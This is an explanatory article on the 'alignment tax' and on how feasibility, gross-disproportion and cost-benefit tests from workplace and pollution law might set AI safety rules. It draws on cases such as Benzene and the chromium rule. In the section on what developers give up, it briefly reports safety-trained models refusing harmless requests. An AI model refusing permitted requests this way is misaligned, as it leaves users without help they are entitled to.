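# Feasibility Standards and Cost-Benefit Tests for AI Safety Rules

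## The alignment tax and the rules that could impose it

The alignment tax is the extra burden of making an artificial intelligence (AI) system safer, compared with building the same system without the safety work. Alignment means getting an AI system to pursue what the people responsible for it intend. No government collects this "tax", and much of it is not money but computing power, lost abilities or months of delay. A safety rule in effect sets how much of this burden developers must bear, and regulators in other fields have used several different tests to decide the amount. AI rules are new, so most of the evidence on how the tests perform comes from older subjects such as car exhaust, workplace chemicals and air pollution.

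### Where the term comes from

Wiktionary's entry for *alignment tax* traces the first recorded use to an August 2019 talk by Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, at an effective altruism conference. Christiano credited the idea to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher who had long warned about advanced AI. In the talk, Christiano described a tension between an AI that is trying to do what its user wants and one that is as competent as possible. The tax is the gap between the two, the "cost that I incur if I insist on alignment".

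The EA Forum's *Alignment tax* summarises Christiano's two approaches to the alignment tax. One is to find ways to pay it, by persuading individual developers or helping groups of them coordinate. The other is to reduce it by making AI methods easier to align. Regulation is mostly a way to get developers to pay the tax.

The term has since taken on a narrower meaning, which engineers often use, and a wider one. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines the tax narrowly, as a model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards, so a model that falls from 80 to 77 has a tax of three points. The *Alignment Tax* entry on LessWrong, a forum where much of the AI safety discussion takes place, also counts developer time and extra computing. The wider meaning suits regulation better, since a rule that delays a release by three months burdens the developer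 even if no test score changes.

### What developers give up

In *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, Jan Leike, then an alignment researcher at OpenAI, divided the alignment tax into performance, development and time-to-deployment taxes. Leike's figures date from the GPT-3 period, so they are useful here as illustrations, not as current estimates.

Extra computing power is the easiest to put a number on. Suppose a safer model does slightly worse at some task. The developer can often recover the loss by having the model answer several times and keeping the best attempt. Two attempts at every request double the computing bill, which Leike calls a 100% tax. Four attempts at one request in ten add three extra runs on a tenth of the requests, or 30%. (Leike's post gives 40%, but that includes the first run, which the developer would have paid for anyway.)

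Safety methods can also make users wait longer. *ALIGNBEAM* (2026) tests a method that works while the model is producing its answer. With one small Llama model, the time per answer rose from 3.3 to 16.9 seconds. A faster setting only about doubled the original wait and kept roughly 80% of the safety.

Safety training can also make models refuse harmless requests, as when a chatbot will not explain how to "kill" a frozen computer program. Researchers tend to count these refusals because they are easy to see, but they are only part of the loss. In *Who Pays More for Safety?* (2026), refusals accounted for most of the performance lost to safety training on one set of test questions. On two other sets, they accounted for much less, and more of the loss came from models giving worse answers.

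Developers may use "unlearning" methods to suppress a model's knowledge of a dangerous subject, such as biological weapons. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), these methods can make models substantially safer but sacrifice some good uses. For example, a model would be less useful to a vaccine researcher who needs the same biology.

The rest of the alignment tax is delay and staff time. Leike estimated that aligning GPT-3 took about nine months, and that it would take about three once OpenAI could reuse its data and code. Leike did not expect that saving to last, because models that do work too hard for people to check will need new methods. Leike also guessed that the staff and research for InstructGPT, the version of GPT-3 that OpenAI trained to follow instructions, cost between 5% and 20% of what GPT-3 had cost to develop. Most of that effort would have been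 the same for a model ten times larger or smaller. A largely fixed cost like this burdens small developers more than large ones, which matters for any rule that depends on what companies can afford.

### Safety work that pays for itself

Sometimes the tax is zero or negative. A language model is hard to use after its initial training because it continues text instead of helping the user. Training it to follow instructions makes it better aligned and easier to sell. In OpenAI's human evaluations, people preferred an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) to the original GPT-3 with 175 billion. Leike cautions that the comparison did not account for content restrictions, which can make a model less useful. A 2021 paper by Amanda Askell and colleagues, quoted in Wiktionary, found that larger models "do not incur significant alignment taxes".

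So nobody should assume the size of the tax, or even its sign. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of research on testing AI safety, argues for measuring safety and usefulness together instead of assuming that safety reduces usefulness. Developers will do the profitable safety work without being told to, so the benefit of a rule comes from requiring the unprofitable work.

### Why a developer may pay too little

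The main reason is that much of the harm falls on other people. If a criminal uses a model to attack a hospital's computers, the patients are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that trained it. The company bears the full cost of a safeguard but only the part of the harm that comes back to it through lawsuits, lost customers or bad publicity.

Lawsuits could in principle make AI developers pay for the harm their systems cause. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) finds little sign that the major developers are too poor to pay damages, which is the usual worry about relying on courts. But it argues that victims will struggle to show whose system caused the harm when many AI systems interact. It also argues that each company has a reason to leave safety research to others, because the research has high upfront costs and its benefits spill over to rivals.

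A company can spend too little on safety even when the harm falls only on participants in the market. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one company that supplies a language model to several competing businesses, such as travel agencies that use it in a customer chatbot. The provider first chooses how much to spend on safety, then bargains with each agency over the fee. The agencies add their own safety training and then compete for customers. When the chatbot gives bad legal advice, the agency's reputation suffers, not the provider's.

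In this model, the provider may spend too little on safety because it recovers through fees only part of the value its safety work creates. The agencies tend to spend more than would maximise the industry's total profit, because an agency with fewer accidents has lower costs and takes business from the others. A legal minimum raises safety spending, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market. Tsoy's model covers everyday errors, not catastrophes. The incentive to prevent catastrophes is presumably weaker, because most victims would have no contract with anyone in the chain.

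Leike thought that a performance tax of even 10% might be prohibitive in a competitive market where customers can switch suppliers easily. OpenAI launched its image generator DALL·E 2 with tighter restrictions than its competitors Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, which reached more users. The products also differed in other ways, so the restrictions may not be why.

In a more recent case, Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, rewrote the voluntary policy that governs its own safeguards in February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reported that the company had dropped a pledge to stop training if it could not be certain a model would be safe, and quoted an executive's remark about competitors "blazing ahead". The current version, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), describes a collective action problem in which one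 careful developer pauses alone and the developers with the weakest protections set the pace. The company adds that this situation "has not yet arisen". Its concern is about stricter future measures, since it had managed its existing safeguards against chemical and biological misuse alone and "at reasonable costs" (Anthropic, 2026).

A rule that binds every competitor removes much of this pressure, because developers don't lose customers by paying a cost their competitors also pay. Developers outside the rule's reach are a separate problem. Someone still has to decide how much cost the rule should impose.

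### Four tests for how much to require

Regulators have broadly four ways to decide:

- A risk-only test sets the level of protection by the danger alone, whatever it costs.
- A feasibility test requires the strictest protection that the industry can technically achieve and can afford without widespread closures.
- A gross-disproportion test requires a measure unless its cost is far out of proportion to the risk it removes; in Britain this goes by the phrase "as low as reasonably practicable", or ALARP.
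- A cost-benefit test requires a measure only if its expected benefits, usually in money, exceed its costs.

A simple example with invented figures shows the differences. Suppose a workshop runs a stamping press that can crush a hand. Without protection, the chance of an injury is 1 in 1,000 each year, and the government values preventing one at $500,000, so the expected harm is $500 a year. The owner can add three protections, each on top of the one before.

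| Protection | Extra cost per year | Chance of injury per year afterwards | Value of the risk it removes per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Metal guard | $200 | 1 in 5,000 | $400 |
| Sensor that stops the press when a hand comes near | $150 | 1 in 20,000 | $75 |
| Robot arm that loads the metal | $1,000 | 1 in 100,000 | $20 |

Under the cost-benefit test the owner must fit only the guard, because the sensor costs $150 but removes $75 of risk. Each step has to be assessed separately. The guard and sensor together cost $350 and remove $475 of risk, so someone who presented them as a package could make the sensor appear to pass.

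The gross-disproportion test would require the sensor as well, because the sensor costs twice its benefit and few people would call that far out of proportion. The robot costs fifty times its benefit, so the test would almost certainly not require it. An inspector or a court has to draw the line somewhere between those two ratios.

Under the feasibility test, the owner must buy the robot too if workshops earn enough from their presses to cover $1,350 a year. The test does not consider the $20. A risk-only rule might go further. If the law treats a yearly chance of one in a million as safe, the risk with the robot is still ten times too high, and the workshop must stop using the press until someone finds a safer method.

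That ranking can reverse. If a press earned its owner only $150 a year, the guard would put workshops out of business, so the feasibility test would not require it, even though its benefits are worth twice its price. A poor industry can face weaker rules under a feasibility test than under a cost-benefit test.

### A standard that ignores cost

The United States has a risk-only rule at the centre of its air pollution law. The Clean Air Act requires the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) to set national limits for common air pollutants at the level "requisite to protect the public health", with "an adequate margin of safety". In 1997 the EPA tightened its limits for ozone and fine particles. The American Trucking Associations, other private parties and three states challenged the new limits, arguing in part that the agency should have considered the cost.

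The U.S. Supreme Court rejected that argument in *Whitman v. American Trucking Assns., Inc.* (2001). The challengers pointed out that a very strict limit could itself damage health by closing industries and impoverishing the people who depend on them. Justice Antonin Scalia, writing for eight of the nine justices on this question, called that "unquestionably true". But Congress had known this too, and had dealt with it elsewhere in the Act, such as by allowing the EPA to extend deadlines for essential plants when no adequate controls were available. Many other sections expressly mention cost, and the justices declined to read permission to consider it into the words "requisite" and "adequate margin".

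The ruling did not require the EPA to eliminate all risk. Ozone and fine particles do some harm at any concentration above zero, so evidence of harm alone cannot determine the limit, and the agency must still judge how much protection is sufficient without being more than necessary. The Act bars the EPA from considering cost when it sets the standards, but each state can consider cost when it decides which polluters must cut their emissions and by how much.

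### Who must prove what

The test also determines which evidence is worth submitting. The EPA has to answer significant public comments on a proposed air standard, and the U.S. Supreme Court noted that comments about cost are not significant if cost is irrelevant. The challengers suspected the agency of secretly weighing costs, which the Court said would have been a reason to strike the standards down if they had proved it. Under a feasibility test, the same cost figures would be central, and engineers and accountants would argue over whether the equipment works and whether firms would survive buying it. Unlike a feasibility test, a cost-benefit test also requires a dollar value for an injury such as a lost hand, and the probability of that injury.

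The burden of proof also tends to differ between the two tests. A cost-benefit test usually requires whoever wants a safety measure to show that it is worth the money. Gross disproportion makes the measure the default, so a company that wants to leave it out has to show that the cost is excessive.

Who bears the burden of proof may matter little for a stamping press, since accident records supply the probability of harm, but it could decide the outcome for advanced AI. When Anthropic revised its policy, it said that its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk of helping a weapon-maker was low. The tests were not enough to show that the risk was high either. A long laboratory trial gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models are available by the time such studies finish. On that evidence, a regulator who had to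 prove that a safeguard's benefits exceed its costs would probably fail, and so would a developer who had to prove that the model was safe without it. Anthropic now recommends that all frontier developers, the companies training the most capable models, bear the burden by making a strong argument for safety, with third parties judging whether the argument is good enough.

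## The feasibility test

Congress wrote the feasibility test into American workplace law in the Occupational Safety and Health Act of 1970. The Act requires the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) to limit toxic substances, "to the extent feasible", so that no employee suffers "material impairment of health" even after a working lifetime of exposure. According to *OSHA's Feasibility Policy* (2016), a note in the *Harvard Law Review*, Congress added "to the extent feasible" after Senator Peter Dominick warned that the original wording could "close every business" in the country. Waisman (2016), in *Equity and Feasibility Regulation*, counts pollution laws that call for the "best available technology" as the same kind of rule.

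### The Benzene and Cotton Dust rulings

OSHA's early policy was to push exposure to any cancer-causing chemical as low as industry could manage. Benzene, which occurs in petrol and solvents, causes leukaemia. In 1978 the agency cut the limit for benzene in air from 10 parts per million to 1, without estimating how many lives the change would save, and the oil industry sued. In *Industrial Union Department v. American Petroleum Institute* (1980), known as the Benzene case, the Supreme Court struck down the new limit. Justice John Paul Stevens wrote in the lead opinion that a safe workplace need not be free of all risk. Before considering what is feasible, OSHA has to show that workers face a significant risk at the existing limit and that a lower one would reduce it.

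Stevens wrote, for example, that a one-in-a-billion chance of dying from a drink of chlorinated water is clearly not significant, while a one-in-a-thousand chance of dying from regularly breathing petrol vapour might well be. OSHA has since used one death per thousand workers, over a 45-year career, as a rough benchmark. The agency must show that a significant risk is more likely than not, but it does not need scientific certainty and may make cautious assumptions when the data are thin.

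The Benzene ruling left open whether OSHA also has to weigh the cost of a limit against its benefits. Textile companies argued that it does in their challenge to the limit on cotton dust, which causes the lung disease byssinosis, or brown lung. In *American Textile Manufacturers Institute v. Donovan* (1981), the Cotton Dust case, the Court disagreed. It read "feasible" as "capable of being done" and concluded that Congress had already done the weighing by putting workers' health above every consideration except those that make protection unachievable. So OSHA has to estimate how many workers a substance will kill, but it does not have to put a dollar value on their deaths. The mills later complied for far less than OSHA had forecast.

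### How OSHA sets a limit

The rule on hexavalent chromium shows the whole procedure. This form of the metal is used in pigments, plating and stainless steel. The old limit, 52 micrograms per cubic metre of air, dated from 1971 and was meant to protect workers' noses. By the late 1980s health agencies had recognised that it causes cancer, and OSHA's *Occupational Exposure to Hexavalent Chromium* (2006) cut the limit to 5 micrograms.

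OSHA first estimated that 45 years of exposure at the old limit would cause 101 to 351 extra lung cancer deaths per 1,000 workers, at least a hundred times the benchmark.

It then listed the controls employers could use. Some are mechanical, such as ventilation and enclosures, and others are working habits, such as keeping lids on containers. OSHA leaves respirators off this list. It orders workers to wear them where other controls fall short, but avoids relying on them because they are uncomfortable and make it harder to talk and work. The *Harvard Law Review* note describes this as puzzling, since a device that OSHA orders people to wear must be feasible in the ordinary sense.

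The next step is technological feasibility, meaning whether the industry can install controls that meet the limit. The courts give OSHA a good deal of freedom here. Under *United Steelworkers v. Marshall*, a 1980 appeals court decision, the agency has to show a reasonable possibility that the typical firm can meet the limit in most of its operations. The technology may be only "conceived", so long as industry could refine and distribute it by the deadline. OSHA can therefore require a level that no plant has ever reached. It had proposed a chromium limit of 1 microgram, but decided that too many workplaces, especially in welding, could not meet it without respirators. At 1 microgram, 9.5% of exposed workers would have needed them, compared with 3.5% at 5 micrograms.

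OSHA tests economic feasibility last. For each industry, it divides the yearly cost of compliance by revenue and by profit. If the cost is below 1% of revenue and below 10% of profit, OSHA presumes that the industry can afford the rule, because fuel bills, rents and taxes change by that much in an ordinary year without ruining firms. In an industry with $1 billion in sales and $50 million in profit, the revenue threshold alone would allow $10 million in costs, but the profit threshold lowers the limit to $5 million. The profit threshold is the stricter one in any industry whose profit is less than 10% of revenue.

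OSHA looks more closely at any industry above either threshold. At the 5-microgram limit, nine industries exceeded the revenue figure and 22 exceeded the profit figure. In many of them, firms rarely did chromium work and could drop it. Only six industries depended on it, and OSHA concluded that they could bear the costs too. At a 1-microgram limit, electroplating's costs would have reached 2.7% of revenue and 65% of profit. OSHA doubted that this would eliminate the industry, but recovering the money would have meant almost tripling the usual yearly price increase, and OSHA thought that older and less profitable shops might not manage that.

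The agency does not have to keep every firm in business. The appeals court allowed limits that "portend disaster for some marginal firms", provided they do not threaten the existence or competitive structure of the industry as a whole. The agency cannot set limits stricter than that, which can leave a lot of danger in place. At 5 micrograms, OSHA still expected 10 to 45 extra deaths per 1,000 workers, a risk it called "clearly significant".

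In practice OSHA often stops tightening exposure limits well before firms run out of money. The *Harvard Law Review* note examines four rules, on cadmium, butadiene, chromium and silica, and finds that technology was the limiting factor each time. The plainest example is butadiene, a gas used to make synthetic rubber, for which OSHA cut the limit from 1,000 parts per million to 1. Compliance cost no affected industry more than 0.44% of its revenue. Labour unions had asked for 0.2 parts per million, and OSHA still expected between 1.3 and 8.1 extra deaths per 1,000 workers at 1 part per million. It never explained why it went no lower, beyond noting that industry and labour had agreed on that limit.

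The feasibility test lets OSHA demand new technology, but the limits it produces tend to be based on current good practice. This is partly because OSHA must support its findings with "substantial evidence". The agency gets this evidence mostly by visiting plants and surveying firms, and plant visits show what companies already do.

### Driesen's defence: who pays matters

David Driesen, a law professor at Syracuse University, has done the most to defend the test. In his 2005 paper *Distributing the Costs of Environmental, Health, and Safety Protection*, he argued that the distribution of a rule's cost can matter more than the total. *Two Cheers for Feasible Regulation*, his 2011 reply to critics, opens with an example that shows why.

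Suppose it would cost an industry $10 million to prevent one painful death from cancer. If the industry sells a million televisions a year, it can add $10 to the price of each, and no buyer is much worse off. Now suppose that spending the $10 million would shut down much of the industry and put 10,000 people out of work. An analyst who only adds up dollars treats the two cases alike, and would probably reject both rules, because $10 million was more than agencies usually assigned to a life at the time. Driesen would impose the first rule, but thinks a reasonable person could accept or reject the second, and that it makes sense for a legislature to tell its agencies to hold back in that case.

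The reasoning is that costs spread over many people usually do little harm to anyone, while concentrated costs can be devastating. Cancer and job loss are both concentrated harms. Driesen cites research in which people who lost their jobs remained less happy even after they found new ones. By contrast, studies tend to find little link between happiness and consumption beyond a certain minimum. Driesen also notes that predicted price rises often don't happen, because firms find cheaper ways to comply.

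The television example works partly because it involves only one rule. A hundred such rules would add $1,000 to the price of a set, which buyers would notice. Driesen responds that legislators should periodically look back at the combined cost of whole programmes, instead of making agencies price each rule.

Waisman also defends the test, but objects to one part of this argument. Driesen claims that widely spread costs "deserve no weight" against serious harm to individuals, and says this serves overall well-being. But a dollar taken from each of 100,000 people is still $100,000, and anyone adding up well-being has to count it. Waisman thinks the argument is about fairness between people, and uses the chromium figures to make that case. Tightening the limit from 10 micrograms to 5 lowered each worker's yearly risk of fatal lung cancer from 1 in 769 to 1 in 1,521. At the $6.8 million that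 OSHA used for the value of a life, the reduction is worth more than $4,000 to each worker. The extra $112 million in cost would probably come to less than $100 for each consumer. Asking consumers to pay that seems fair, even if the total cost is larger than the total benefit.

### Masur and Posner's attack

In *Against Feasibility Analysis*, Masur and Posner (2010) examined the chromium rule and an Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) rule on pollution from pulp and paper mills, and concluded that the test "should have no place in government regulation".

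Their main complaint is that the feasibility test leads to both overregulation and underregulation. Because the agency ignores what consumers pay, a rule that barely reduces a risk can go through at enormous cost as long as no plants close. A dangerous industry can also escape a strict rule because it is too poor to survive it. Posner had already written, with Matthew Adler, that "a sufficiently harmful industry should be bankrupted".

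Driesen replies that they assume what they need to prove. They use "too much" and "too little" regulation to mean more or less than the amount at which costs and benefits balance. Anyone who accepts that balance as the goal will find fault with a test that has a different goal. The television example is meant to raise the question of whether this balance is the right goal, and Driesen says they never answer it.

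OSHA's own estimates for chromium also show how little help the balance can be. Driesen reproduces these figures, in millions of dollars a year, from Masur and Posner's article:

| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Cost | Benefit |
|---|---|---|
| 20 | 109–112 | 13–288 |
| 10 | 165–170 | 25–584 |
| 5 | 273–282 | 36–896 |
| 1 | 552–570 | 53–1,382 |
| 0.5 | 996–1,033 | 57–1,496 |
| 0.25 | 1,762–1,815 | 60–1,587 |

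At every limit except the strictest, the cost falls within the range of possible benefits. Tightening the limit from 10 micrograms to 5 costs about $110 million more and brings extra benefits of $11 million to $312 million. The feasibility test pointed to a limit of 5, and Masur and Posner concede that the best limit could be anywhere from 1 to 10.

The feasibility test's clear answer helps an agency that has to pick a number and defend it in court. But the answer is clear because OSHA leaves the size of the benefit out of the final choice, which doesn't make the benefit any less uncertain. Driesen makes the same criticism of cost-benefit analysis, which gets its clear theoretical answer by leaving out who pays.

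Driesen concedes more on underregulation. One reply is that many industries contribute to most pollution problems, so an agency can make up for a lenient rule on one by being stricter with others. Another is that Congress can pass a tougher law for a particular substance. Driesen admits that the principle of concentrated harm cannot settle a choice between closing many plants and leaving people to die, which is one reason the article gives the feasibility test only qualified support.

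Masur and Posner's other objections are practical:

- **Defining the industry.** Whether closures are "widespread" depends on how many plants the agency counts. If a rule closes ten specialist shops, that may be all the specialists or 1% of metalworking. Driesen agrees, but finds the same problem in cost-benefit analysis. When a federal appeals court overturned the EPA's phase-out of asbestos, the whole rule cost about $2 million to $4 million per life saved. The court condemned it by looking at asbestos pipe alone, where the cost was $43 million to $76 million.
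- **Existing technology.** Agencies rarely demand technology that does not exist yet, because courts make such rules hard to justify. Driesen expects a cost-benefit requirement to make this worse. Under the feasibility test an agency only needs reason to think that a future device will work and won't ruin the industry, whereas a cost-benefit test would also call for a good estimate of its price.
- **The order of rules.** If an industry can survive either of two rules but not both, the one that arrives first goes through, even if the other would save more lives. Cost-benefit results also depend on timing. In an invented example of Driesen's, a $100 million rule to stop factories sucking in fish fails while a river is dirty, because it would save only $50 million worth. Once other rules have cleaned the river and the fish return, it would save $200 million worth and passes.

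The mill case also raises the question of how many closures are too many. The EPA's three options would have closed two, four or nine of 158 mills, and it chose the one that closed two. Driesen says that a legislature could remove the doubt by fixing a percentage, such as 10%. Under that threshold the EPA would have had to choose the strictest option, since nine mills are less than 6% of the total. The agency's reading of "widespread" was therefore much more lenient towards the mills than Driesen's example, and the mills' neighbours got less protection as a result.

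Driesen is right that both tests share most of these practical flaws. The remaining disagreement is about whether a large cost should count when everyone pays a little of it.

### Applying the test to AI

Nearly all of this experience comes from factories. Driesen suggests in a footnote that for other activities a regulator could ask how strict a rule can become without "widespread abandonment of the regulated activity", but does not develop the idea. Keating (2018), in *Is Cost-Benefit Analysis the Only Game in Town?*, has a similar formula, in which regulators reduce risk as far as they can "without killing the activity in question".

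Before an AI regulator bound by something like the Benzene ruling could consider which safeguards the industry could afford, it would have to show that a significant risk was more likely than not. It might be unable to show this. OSHA could estimate cancer deaths from chromium at each level of exposure, but nobody has comparable data for a catastrophe caused by an AI system, and Anthropic's tests for biological risk neither clearly established the risk nor ruled it out. A legislature could avoid this problem by declaring the risk significant in the law itself.

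The regulator would then have to decide what "the activity" is. It might be training frontier models, selling AI services in general, or helping biologists with their research, and the same rule could end one of these without affecting the others. This is the industry-definition problem again, but AI activities have fewer natural boundaries than a paper mill does.

The small number of frontier developers makes "widespread" hard to apply. OSHA can accept the loss of a few marginal shops among thousands. If there were only five frontier developers, a rule that drove out one would remove a fifth of the industry, twice the share Driesen uses as an example. A rule that left only two developers might also count as damaging the industry's competitive structure, even if those two trained as many models as before. So what the weakest developer can afford could end up limiting what regulators require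 of the richest. This is a particular risk with AI because much of the alignment tax is a fixed cost, which is a heavier burden for small companies.

OSHA dealt with a similar problem when it regulated cadmium, a toxic metal. Where compliance would have cost an industry 20% or more of its profit, the agency allowed a higher concentration in the air and required workers to wear respirators to bring their exposure down to the general limit. An AI regulator could similarly excuse a smaller developer from the most expensive safeguards but restrict who can use its model, so that the public would face about the same risk.

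If the regulator looked instead at what the richest developers can pay, the test would allow costly requirements. A hypothetical company with $40 billion in yearly sales could spend up to $400 million a year on safeguards before crossing OSHA's 1% threshold, and crossing it would only prompt closer scrutiny. The threshold of 10% of profits is less useful because frontier developers have often run at a loss while investors paid for their growth, and any spending on safeguards would put a company without profits over the threshold. The regulator would have to judge whether investors would keep funding developers under the rule, which is hard to forecast.

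Driesen's reason for stopping at closures, to spare workers a devastating loss, also has less force here. A frontier developer employs few people compared with an industry like textiles, and most of them could probably find other work quickly. A closure might do more harm to the businesses and patients who depend on the company's models, so the regulator has a reason to consider how easily they could switch to another supplier.

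The case for strictness also depends on who faces the danger. Some AI harms fall on a few people, as when a criminal uses a model to empty someone's bank account, and the television argument applies to these harms as it does to cancer. A catastrophe could threaten almost everyone, including the customers who would pay for the safeguards. Waisman describes Keating's idea of a "community of risk", in which people impose similar dangers on one another and gain similar benefits, as drivers do on public roads. A typical member of such a community can weigh the danger against the benefit directly, much as a cost-benefit test does. People who rarely use AI but would still die in a catastrophe don't gain similar benefits, so fairness to them is still an argument for going further than a cost-benefit test would.

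### When the cost is lost capability

A safeguard can make a model less useful without putting any developer out of business. Suppose every developer has to remove dangerous knowledge about viruses from its models, and a vaccine researcher loses a useful assistant as a result. Every model has lost the same knowledge, so the researcher cannot switch to a better one, and the developers' sales may hardly change. A regulator who looked only at revenue and profit would see no obstacle to the rule, and could keep adding such requirements until customers gave up on AI or investors stopped funding its development.

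*ALIGNBEAM* shows the difficulty on a small scale. Its faster setting gave users about four-fifths of the safety of the slower one and cut the wait for each answer by roughly ten seconds. If users would tolerate the longer wait, the feasibility test requires the slower setting, and the regulator never has to ask whether the extra safety is worth the extra ten seconds.

Driesen would presumably reply that ten seconds, like $10 on a television, is a small burden that many people share. That seems a fair answer for waiting times, up to a point, but it is less convincing for the vaccine researcher, whose loss is large and falls on one small group. By Driesen's own principle, such a concentrated loss ought to count, but a test that measures closures would miss it.

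One remedy is to treat each kind of use as a separate activity. The regulator would then tighten a safeguard until the people doing that work began to abandon AI for it. For example, it would stop tightening the rule on virus knowledge when vaccine researchers began to give up on the models. This brings lost capability into the test, but the test still ignores serious losses that don't drive users away. It also needs an exception for uses that the law is intended to end. Otherwise, the regulator would have to relax a safeguard because it had stopped people from asking AI systems how to make a virus more contagious.

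The test helps least when no adequate safeguard exists. If nobody has conceived of a control that would make a new model safe, the test requires only the best available measures, and a developer that applies them may go ahead despite the remaining risk. For air pollution, Driesen could answer that stricter rules on other industries would make up the difference, but that does not help if a single model could cause a catastrophe. To stop such a model from being trained, the legislature would have to ban the training or adopt a risk-only rule for models of that kind.

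## The cost-benefit test and the gross-disproportion variant

Unlike a feasibility test, a cost-benefit test can account for the vaccine researcher's lost assistant and the ten extra seconds of waiting, if somebody puts a price on them. The analyst must also estimate how likely the harm is and how much a safeguard would reduce it, which is hard for factories and much harder for advanced AI.

### The calculation step by step

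The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, includes a worked example about a chemical plant in its *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* for inspectors. An explosion at the plant would kill 20 people, permanently injure 40, seriously injure 100 and slightly injure 200. The plant has a 25-year lifetime, and the owner wants to know how much it would be reasonable to spend on removing the danger.

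The analyst starts with a baseline, which is what would happen without the new measure. For the plant, this is a 1 in 100,000 chance of an explosion each year. Baselines are harder to settle for AI. Frontier developers often report only the risk that a new model adds, and the comparison varies. It may be with human performance, the company's own last model or a competitor's, for example. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) warns of a "boiling frog" effect, in which each release adds little to a rising baseline while the total risk keeps growing.

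The analyst next has to estimate how much of the risk the measure removes. HSE's example assumes that the measure prevents every explosion, but most real measures remove only part of a risk.

The analyst then converts the harm into money. In 2003 prices, the checklist uses £1,336,800 for a death and twice that for a death from cancer. Values for injuries range from £300 for cuts and bruises to £207,200 for a permanent disability.

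The figure for a death is called the value of a statistical life. It reflects what many people would accept or pay for small changes in their own risk, not what any particular person is worth. American agencies derive it from wages. Suppose workers in a dangerous job earn $700 a year more than similar workers in a safe one, and face an extra 1 in 10,000 chance of dying each year. Ten thousand of them together earn an extra $7 million a year, and on average one more of them dies, so the value is $7 million. Driesen notes that wage studies produce a wide range of values and agencies differ in which ones they use.

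For deaths at the plant, the expected benefit is 20 × £1,336,800 × 1/100,000 × 25 years, or £6,684. Adding the injuries brings it to £9,283. The general formula for one year is:

expected net benefit = (p₀ − p₁) × H − C

Here p₀ is the yearly probability of the harm without the measure, p₁ is the probability with it, H is the money value of the harm and C is the cost of the measure that year. To cover several years, the analyst divides each year's result by (1 + r)ᵗ and adds up the discounted results, where r is the discount rate and t is the number of years from now.

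Discounting reflects the fact that people usually prefer to have benefits sooner and pay costs later. HSE's guidance sets a discount rate of at least 3.5% a year for costs but at most 1.5% for safety benefits, because people value safety more as they get richer. The plant's £9,283 is worth about £7,700 when discounted at 1.5% and about £6,100 at 3.5%. The rate matters most for distant harm. At 1.5%, a death 50 years from now counts for nearly half as much as a death today, but at 7%, a rate American agencies have often used, it counts for only about 3% as much.

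### Three criteria that share one name

The last step is to compare costs with benefits, and people who say that a rule "passes a cost-benefit test" can mean different things by it. Driesen distinguishes three criteria:

- Maximise net benefit. The regulator tightens the rule until one more step would cost more than it gains.
- Benefits must exceed costs. Several options may satisfy this at once, and most of them will be weaker or stricter than the best one.
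- Costs must not grossly exceed benefits. Cass Sunstein, a law professor who headed the White House office that reviews regulations from 2009 to 2012, has supported this version.

OSHA's chromium estimates show how much the three can differ. The figures below are the midpoints of OSHA's ranges, in millions of dollars a year. The ranges are very wide, so the midpoints are arbitrary, but they allow a comparison.

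| Limit (micrograms per cubic metre) | Cost | Benefit | Net benefit | Extra cost per extra dollar of benefit, compared with the row above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 111 | 151 | 40 | $0.73 (compared with the old limit) |
| 10 | 168 | 305 | 137 | $0.37 |
| 5 | 278 | 466 | 188 | $0.68 |
| 1 | 561 | 718 | 157 | $1.13 |
| 0.5 | 1,015 | 777 | −238 | $7.70 |
| 0.25 | 1,789 | 824 | −965 | $16.50 |

Net benefit is largest at 5 micrograms. Benefits exceed costs at 20, 10, 5 and 1, so a regulator that requires only that benefits exceed costs could defend any of the four. A regulator that accepts costs of up to three times the benefits would stop at 1 microgram if it compared each limit with the next-loosest one, because the next step costs almost $8 for each dollar of benefit. If it compared each limit with the old one, even 0.25 micrograms would pass, because the total cost is 2.2 times the total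 benefit.

Driesen complains that Masur and Posner mix up these criteria. They start by requiring only that benefits exceed costs, and later fault OSHA for not choosing the option with the largest net benefit.

### Who checks the analysis in the United States

American agencies do these calculations largely because presidents have ordered them to. Ronald Reagan's Executive Order 12291 of 1981 barred agencies, as far as the law allowed, from issuing rules unless the benefits outweighed the costs. Bill Clinton's Executive Order 12866 of 1993, which is still in force, requires only that the benefits "justify" the costs. It also tells agencies to choose the approach with the largest net benefit unless a statute, such as OSHA's, requires something else.

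An agency sends its draft rule and analysis to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), part of the White House budget office. OIRA's staff question the analysis, collect objections from other departments and negotiate changes. The agency then publishes the proposal for public comment, revises it and sends the final version back to OIRA. The strictest requirements apply to rules with large economic effects, traditionally $100 million a year or more.

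Opponents cannot sue an agency for breaking the executive order, but they can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act, which forbids "arbitrary" and "capricious" decisions, or under the statute that authorises the rule. The weight given to costs then depends mainly on the statute's wording. In *Whitman*, the Supreme Court held that the Clean Air Act did not allow costs to be considered in setting ozone and particle limits, but two of its later rulings on other provisions supported considering costs.

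*Entergy v. Riverkeeper* (2009) concerned power plants that kill fish when they draw in river water for cooling. The Clean Water Act calls for the "best technology available" to minimise the damage. Recirculating the water would have saved the most fish, but it would have cost about $3.5 billion a year. The EPA chose measures costing $389 million, and let a plant do less if its costs were "significantly greater" than the benefits. Riverkeeper, an environmental group, argued that the Act did not permit this weighing, but the Supreme Court held that the "best" technology can reasonably mean the most efficient one. In dissent, Justice Stevens noted that the EPA had put a money value on only the 1.8% of affected fish and shellfish that people catch.

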